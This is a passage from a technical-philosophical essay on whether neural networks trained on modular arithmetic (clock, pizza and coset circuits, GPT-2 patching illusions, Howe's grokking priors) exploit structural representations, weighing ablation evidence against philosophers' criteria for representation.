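Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model completed sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". The researchers searched for directions that would make the model choose the other name. They suspected the MLP layers because each has 3,072 neurons that feed into only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 directions have no effect on the layer's output. The table shows the percentage of the correct name's logit lead that each patch removed. A value above 100 means the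 model preferred the wrong name on average.

| Location of patch | Everything there | One direction found by search | Connected part of that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | −8 | 46.7 | 13.5 |
| Residual stream | 123.6 | 140.7 | 127.5 |

The MLP direction is suspicious because patching it has a large effect although patching the whole layer does not, and because it loses most of that effect when its disconnected part is removed. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect after the same removal.

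Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because a network's states naturally vary in some directions that do not affect the next layer, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part. They show that this is true even of the third unit in the copying network, whose direction splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. By their calculation, patching along the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20 percent of the original effect.

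That figure depends on the choice of scale. Stretching (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1, as ordinary patching requires, gives an output of 5 again. But the connected part of the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 when stretched to length 1, and without stretching it keeps 40 percent of its effect, more than the genuine direction does. The test therefore cannot identify the illusory direction in this network with or without stretching, as Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the labels are artificial here, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles.

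The disagreement about GPT-2 is partly about how to measure a patch's effect. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also object that a patch can remove half the logit lead by lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, which doesn't change the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same signal, so a component is important if patching it removes half the lead, even if that patch alone cannot change the answer.

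Whether we call the effect an illusion matters little for requirement 3, because a patch that works only by activating a normally inactive pathway shows what the network can do but not how it usually succeeds. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix is less vulnerable to this problem because they fitted it to GPT-J's states instead of searching for directions that changed the answer. They also patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely.

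### Matrices and cosets

Even an ablation without these faults may fit more than one account of the algorithm. Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. studied the same kind of small network, trained to work out which permutation of five objects results from applying two in turn, but they reached different conclusions about the algorithm it uses.

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network turns each of its two input permutations into a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. It then compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer, and the right answer scores highest. The clock algorithm is a special case where the matrix for a number a rotates the plane by the angle wa. Their main network used two families of matrices: single-entry matrices that record whether a permutation is even or odd, and four-by-four matrices.

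The ablations support this account. The intact network had a loss of 2.38 × 10⁻⁶. Deleting the four-by-four products from the hidden neurons raised the loss to 7.55, while deleting the one-entry products raised it only to 0.0009. Together, the two families have 17 entries. Keeping only the corresponding 17 directions in the output weights lowered the loss by 12 percent, while removing only those directions raised it to 4.80, about chance level.

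Stander and colleagues explain the same kind of network with cosets. A coset is a set of permutations with something in common, such as all those that move object 1 to the fifth place. Each hidden neuron adds a value for the first permutation to a value for the second, and each value depends only on which coset the permutation belongs to. In one example, the possible values are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The two values cancel exactly when the combined permutation belongs to a particular coset, so if the neuron is active, the answer is not in that coset. Enough of these neurons together rule out every answer but one, so the network doesn't need to multiply matrices.

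The ablations that tested the coset explanation also succeeded. Removing the neurons that did not follow the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks, and the other two stayed at 98 or 99 percent. Both sets of ablations can succeed because a pattern that is constant on each coset consists of Fourier components from the same matrix families. Deleting a matrix family therefore also deletes the coset pattern.

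Stander and colleagues compared the two accounts using an intervention for which the accounts predict different results. Hidden neurons in these networks replace negative totals with zero, so they give the same output for a negative total as for an exact cancellation. If the coset account is right, replacing negative totals with their absolute values should improve the network without retraining. The loss fell from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³, which they argue the matrix account does not predict.

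The coset account was also incomplete. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied group-operation networks and found that the matrices rearrange a small set of learned vectors, a structure that links the two accounts. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for only 45 percent of the networks, but the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. Calculating the guaranteed accuracy was about three times as fast as checking every input.

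### Clocks, pizzas and approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues extended the coset idea to modular addition. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder selects a coset, and the two cosets share only that number.

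A prime modulus cannot be split up in this way, but a neuron at a given frequency is active for a run of neighbouring places on that frequency's circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a run an approximate coset. Runs from several frequencies overlap most at the right answer. McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas both carry out this abstract algorithm and differ only in the details. As evidence, they report that accuracy stayed the same under a wide range of training conditions when they replaced first-layer neurons with simple waves.

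Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, compared the shapes formed by the networks' internal states. The input to each first-layer neuron is roughly a wave in the first number plus a wave in the second. If each neuron's two waves have the same phase as each other, the neurons at that frequency receive only the vector sum of two points on a circle, one for each number. These sums fill a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the two phases are independent, the neurons receive both points separately, and the states form a torus, the surface of a ring. The disc is a projection of the torus.

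Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs to add modulo 59. The designs that other researchers had associated with clocks and with pizzas both mostly produced discs, with very similar distributions of phases. From this, the team concludes that the clock circuit does not occur naturally. Their conclusion concerns how the networks combine the two numbers before the first hidden layer. It does not undermine the logit ablations by Nanda and colleagues, because the logits in all four designs still approximated a circle of sums.

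A circle and its approximate cosets are two descriptions of one structure, because both depend on how many steps apart two numbers are. No intervention could change one without changing the other. A disc of vector sums and a circle of sums, however, are different structures. Modulo 7, the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 share a place on the circle but lie at different distances from the centre of the disc. Deleting the frequency removes whichever structure the network uses, so this ablation cannot meet requirement 3 for a claim that the network exploits one in particular.

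Causal scrubbing, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes, could help show whether part of a network represents only the sum or follows the pizza formula. It replaces activations with those from other inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent. For example, an experimenter could run a network on 4 + 5 but take its hidden activations at frequency 1 from a run on 3 + 6. The output should stay the same if those activations represent only the sum, but under the pizza formula the right answer's score at that frequency should fall from 0.90 to 0.22.

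## Whether success depends on the match with arithmetic

Most of the interventions described so far change the network but keep the same correct answers, so they do not show whether requirement 4 is met. An experimenter can test this by changing the task.

### Changing the task

The seven-number clock gets every sum wrong when each number moves one step forward, because every answer is then 2 too high. If the task were a + b + 2 modulo 7, the altered clock would get all 49 answers right and the original clock would get none.

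If an experimenter rotates the circle by δ places and asks for a + b + t, the clock's answer is off by 2δ − t places, counted around the circle. Across all 49 combinations of seven rotations and seven tasks, the loss depends only on the size of this error.

| Places between the clock's answer and the required one | Answers correct, of 49 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.40 |
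| 3 | 0 | 3.08 |

Each rotation succeeds at exactly one of the seven tasks, and all rotations have the same average loss across them. The rotation alone therefore predicts the clock's answers but not its loss on a given task. The match between rotation and task predicts the loss in all 49 cases. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski made the same argument about the rat with two mazes.

A lookup table would pass this test too, because it gives the same answers as the clock after each of these rotations. Only its loss might differ. If the table gives all wrong answers the same low score, its loss is the same whether it misses by one place or by three.

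The circles predict on which wrong tasks a real network should do least badly. If the five cosines in the logits of Nanda and colleagues' network had equal amplitudes, an answer 16 too high would score 2.6 out of a possible 5, and an answer 1 too high would score −2.0. The network should therefore have a lower loss when scored on a + b + 16 than on a + b + 1, although 16 is further from 0 on the number line. This test requires only the logits, so the result would concern the network's output and not the earlier states that represent the inputs.

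Adding a constant to the answers only renames them, so changing the operation is a more demanding test. Multiplying the numbers 1 to 6 modulo 7 has the same structure as adding modulo 6, because multiplying two numbers adds their positions modulo 6 in the list 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, counting from 0. Suppose a clock has six numbers at the corners of a hexagon, either in their usual order (with 6 standing in for 0) or in the order of that list. The read-out adds the positions of two numbers and returns the number at the resulting corner. For 2 and 5, the usual order gives 1, which is 2 + 5 modulo 6, and the list order gives 3, which is 2 × 5 modulo 7. The table shows how many of the 36 answers are right.

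| Order around the hexagon | Addition modulo 6 | Multiplication modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 36 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 | 3 | 36 |

The two hexagons have the same shape and the same distances between corners. They differ only in which number is at which corner, and neither is better across the two tasks.

An experimenter could do the same with larger networks by fixing the embedding in one order or the other, training the later layers on part of each table and testing them on the rest. Layers that only memorised answers would do equally well on the training examples in all four combinations of order and operation, and fail on unseen examples. Layers that used the circle should do best on unseen examples when the order suits the operation. But with enough training, the later layers might build the missing circle themselves. The experiment would then compare how quickly networks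 learn rather than how well a finished network uses its circle.

### Adding structure during training

The same difficulty affects the most direct attempt to give addition networks the right structure. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, trained one-layer transformers on 30 percent of the sums modulo 97 and added a second term to the loss. This term rewarded a network for giving similar final states to examples in the same group and dissimilar states to examples in different groups. Howe compared three groupings:

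- By sum, so that 3 + 5 belongs with 4 + 4.
- By difference, so that 5 + 3 belongs with 6 + 4, because 5 − 3 = 6 − 4. This is a coherent structure but the wrong one for addition.
- At random, with groups of the same sizes as the sum groups.

A run counted as successful if accuracy on unseen sums reached 95 percent within 50,000 passes through the data.

| Grouping | Successful runs | Median passes needed | Fastest run |
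|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 19,950 | 5,500 |
| By sum | 22 of 30 | 24,400 to 33,325, depending on the strength of the term | 2,000 |
| By difference | 14 of 15 | 25,200 | 12,950 |
| Random | 0 of 20 | More than 50,000 | None |
| None, with weights scaled to match | 0 of 15 | More than 50,000 | None |

The last row is a control for weight size. Grouping by sum made the weights two to three times larger in total, so Howe trained ordinary networks while forcing their weights to that same total size at every pass. None of them succeeded, so larger weights alone cannot explain the successes with sum groups. The random groups are a better control for the added term, because they put the same kind of pressure on the network.

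Howe attributes the results to the features each grouping requires. A network can compute differences from the same sines and cosines as sums, so grouping by difference still encourages circles. The network can satisfy random groups only by memorising them. In a companion paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), Howe tested this explanation by grouping pairs according to the tens digits of both numbers, a coherent pattern that does not suit circles. Only one of 15 runs succeeded.

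These are good reasons to think the kind of structure matters for learning, but they do not show that success rises with how closely the structure matches arithmetic. The sum groups fit the task exactly, yet a smaller share of runs succeeded with them than with difference groups or no groups, though the gap between 22 of 30 and 14 of 15 could easily be chance. Sum groups produced the fastest runs. With the term at its strongest, the median run took 20 percent fewer passes than an ordinary run from the same starting point, but at both weaker settings it took about 20 percent more.

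In the companion paper, a much weaker hint worked better. Howe grouped only reversed pairs, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. All 15 runs succeeded, and the median run was 2.7 times as fast as ordinary training. Multiplication also gives the same answer when the inputs are reversed, so this hint is not specific to addition.

Whether any of this counts as raising similarity depends on what the added term rewarded. It rewarded a correspondence between states and answers, but did not require relations among the states to mirror relations among the sums. Ninety-seven separate clusters, one for each sum, would satisfy the sum grouping perfectly in any arrangement. Circles appeared earlier in these networks than in others, but as an indirect effect.

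The measure of success is also different. Ordinary networks reached the same 95 percent accuracy, so the groupings changed only how quickly and reliably networks learned. Learning to add could count as a capacity, but the mechanism would then be the training process, and the finished network would not use the similarity when it adds. Two further results in the companion paper support this reading. Applying the term for only the first 2,000 passes worked better than applying it throughout. When Howe held the weights at the best total size, ordinary training was as fast as training with sum groups, although ordinary training slowed down far more when the weights were larger.

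The experiments therefore show that structure can speed up or block learning, but they do not meet requirement 4. When Howe trained networks on subtraction, for which the difference is the right grouping, four of five runs succeeded with the added term and three of five without it. The same grouping had not sped up addition. A better test would complete this comparison by also trying sum groups on subtraction, with many more runs.

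### Do detectors pass as well?

Requirement 4 may also be too easy to meet, because success depends on a match with the target in some devices that few people would call maps. Facchin's *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* gives the example of a gun's firing pin. The less the pin's position corresponds to the trigger's, the more the gun fires at random. Changing that correspondence would change the gun's success, but it seems wrong to say the pin represents the trigger. Facchin concludes that a state's accuracy can be causally relevant to success without the state being a representation.

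Some philosophers draw the opposite conclusion and put detectors and maps in the same category. Artiga lists Nirshberg and Shapiro among the critics who hold that detectors are structural representations. On their view, detectors and maps differ only in degree.

A thermometer makes the idea plausible. Suppose its column first moves with every degree, then only with every ten degrees, and finally only when the temperature passes 100 °C. The order of its positions always matches the order of temperatures, but in the last case it has only two positions and works as a detector of temperatures above 100 °C. Similarly, a neuron that is active only for odd numbers is a detector, but its two states also form the smallest possible circle, with one position for even numbers and one for odd. Adding two numbers corresponds to adding their positions on this circle. The rules in a bag of heuristics might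 therefore be coarse versions of a clock.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski can accept all this and still deny that detectors exploit the similarity, which was the point of their thermostat with reordered shapes. A defender of the other view could answer that the new shapes still mirror the temperatures if we order them by how the furnace responds. In a network, the read-out would supply this order. But then any read-out that gave right answers would reveal a similarity, so no experiment could show that a network lacked one. It is better to name the relation before the experiment, such as the angle between numbers on the circle of frequency 14, and test whether that relation matters.

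The philosopher William Ramsey asked what a state must do in a system to work as a representation rather than just a link in a causal chain. Gładziejewski answers with four conditions, modelled on maps: the state resembles its target, the system exploits the resemblance to guide its actions, the state can do its work without contact with the target, and the system can detect its errors. Facchin's main argument is that detectors can meet all four.

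The argument about exploitation relies on the order of events in time. If a room warms from 15 to 20 and then to 25 °C, a thermostat's states for those temperatures have to occur in the same order, or the furnace will respond wrongly. Every detector therefore depends on at least one match between relations, because the order of its states has to match the order of the conditions it detects.

Facchin describes robots and an imaginary smoke alarm to address the other conditions. The alarm has to keep ringing while heavy fumes linger after a fire, although its sensor cannot detect them. A capacitor charges while the fire burns and then powers the alarm until the charge runs out. A longer fire leaves both more fumes and more charge, so the charge corresponds to fumes the alarm has no contact with. A timer and a heat-sensitive strip switch the alarm off if there was no fire. The capacitor now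 meets all four conditions, but Facchin thinks it plainly works as a battery.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski have a good reply to the argument about time. The thermostat's states can occur in the wrong order only if some state occurs at the wrong temperature, and Facchin agrees that the states match the temperatures in time purely because they indicate temperatures. Meeting requirement 5 would mean disturbing the order while keeping each state tied to its temperature, which nobody can do. The match in time also has nothing to do with addition, since a network that receives 3 and then 8 has its states for 3 and 8 in that order whether it is a clock or a lookup table.

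They could accept the capacitor as a very simple structural representation. Facchin objects that adding the timer and strip does not change how the capacitor works, so it is unclear why these additions should make it a representation. This objection is about whether to call the capacitor a representation. Both sides can agree that the alarm works only if the charge matches the fumes, and an experiment on a network can establish the same kind of dependence without settling what counts as a representation.

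### Five definitions

Artiga thinks the two sides are probably talking about different things, because they define structural representation differently. Artiga sets out five definitions, each stricter than the one before. In later work, Facchin distinguishes four conceptions. The table applies the main conditions of Artiga's definitions to a network that looks up its answers and to one that adds strictly by rotation.

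| Condition | Lookup table | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses individual states that correspond to items | Yes | Yes |
| The system uses relations among the states | No | Yes |
| Some part of the system responds to those relations | No | Yes |
| The system performs various mathematical operations on the states | No | Yes |
| The system can work without current input | No | No |

Critics who say that detectors qualify are using the loosest definition. The condition about operations comes from the psychologist Gallistel, who contrasts rich uses of numbers with poor ones. The numbers on football shirts are a poor use, since we can use them only to check whether two players are the same person. A lookup table uses its states for numbers in much the same way. A clock makes richer use of its states by multiplying and adding the numbers' sines and cosines.

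Artiga argues that every definition is a problem for those who think that exploiting a similarity makes something a clear case of representation. Loose definitions admit very simple mechanisms. If the definition is strict, the added conditions, rather than the similarity, may be what makes something a clear case, and those conditions need not occur together. For instance, a body clock can keep time for days without light, although it may only detect time.

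Gładziejewski and Miłkowski could reply that the added conditions do not make the similarity irrelevant. A rat that plans a route while standing still succeeds only if the sequence of activity in its brain resembles a route through the maze. Artiga accepts that such planning probably requires a structural correspondence, but points out that simple detection does too. For an addition network, the table suggests that the important distinction in practice is between using individual states and using relations among them. Evidence for requirement 4 alone does not show which of these a network does.

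### Turning one number by another

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also distinguish structural representations from detectors by endogenous control, meaning that the process guiding the system originates inside it. They compare someone who walks a familiar route by reacting to landmarks with a stranger who follows satellite navigation. The landmarks control the first walker's turns, while the stranger's turns depend on what happens inside the device. The device can also plan a trip to a city its user has never visited.

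At first sight, a clock network looks like the navigation device. It receives 55 and 71 but not 13, their sum modulo 113. It produces the state for 13 by rotating the angle for one number by the angle for the other, and its weights determine how the rotation works. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski set three conditions for using a representation without contact with its target: the system must transform the representation, it must use the result for some function, and its success must depend on how well the transformation resembles what it stands for. The clock network meets the first two conditions because it transforms its circles and uses the result to choose an answer. Requirements 4 and 5 address whether its success depends on the resemblance.

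However, the clock turns only when a prompt arrives, and the same prompt always produces the same turn. A lookup table also uses information stored in its weights to produce an answer that was absent from its input. If that is enough for endogenous control, both clocks and tables meet the condition. If the process must continue or vary without new input, neither clocks nor tables do.

A recurrent network might come closer to endogenous control if it read a long list of numbers and kept a running total as a position on a circle. The total would never appear in the input, and each new number would rotate a state that the network itself had produced. During pauses in the list, the network would have to preserve the total without outside correction. An experimenter could rotate the stored total by one place during a pause. If every later answer were off by one, this would show that the internal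 state controls the later steps. But a network that stored the total as an arbitrary label would behave in the same way, so the relations would still need to be tested even if endogenous control were strong. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski agree that endogenous control is not sufficient without exploited similarity.

Their contrast also fits arithmetic awkwardly. A heat detector responds to heat, but the network responds to tokens. Numbers do not cause anything, so no state can be in causal contact with them. Every state that represents a number, even an entry in a table, is therefore free from its target in this sense.

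### Numbers or tokens

A network trained on modular addition receives symbols and learns which output symbol goes with each pair. Its circle therefore corresponds both to the addition of numbers and to a table of symbols. Williams warns that one correspondence can be a side effect of another. For example, a language model's states for colour words mirror similarities among colours, but perhaps only because the use of those words in text mirrors the same similarities. If the model succeeds by tracking how people use the words, it exploits the correspondence with text rather than the one with colours.

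Williams's test, which tightens each correspondence separately, works only if the two correspondences differ somewhere, and they don't in a network trained on correct sums. The table contains every true sum and no false ones, so any change that improves the match with either the table or with arithmetic improves both. An experimenter could therefore show that success depends on the structure of addition modulo 113 without showing whether the network represents numbers or symbols, because the criterion requires only that structure, which numbers and symbols share.

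When some training answers are false, a closer match with arithmetic may not mean more success. In the networks that Liu and Lu trained on partly false tables, keeping only the strongest frequencies made the answers to new sums nearly perfect. But Williams judges success by what training rewarded, which here included the false answers. By that standard, a network that replaced a memorised false answer with the true sum would have failed on that example. The result therefore counts as increased success only if the task is to add correctly rather than to reproduce the table.

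Language models offer more ways to distinguish a correspondence with numbers from one with tokens. Llama uses the same circles for sums of numerals and for questions about months, and its state for "six months after August" produces 14 when patched into an addition prompt. A correspondence with particular tokens cannot easily explain this, because "August" and "8" are different tokens. Both represent positions in a sequence, and one can add to those positions. But text also reflects that structure, so the result does not rule out a correspondence with patterns in text.

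Williams points out that a model trained only to predict text could still represent facts as an intermediate step. To continue a passage by someone bad at geography, it might start from a country's true capital and then adjust the answer. Arithmetic would allow this to be tested more cleanly. An experimenter could train a model on sums by an imaginary pupil whose answers are always 1 too high, so that the likely next token is never the true sum. If the model first computes the true sum on a circle and then adds 1, moving an early state closer to the true sum's position should improve its predictions of the pupil's wrong answers. If the circle corresponds only to what the pupil writes, the same change should make those predictions worse.
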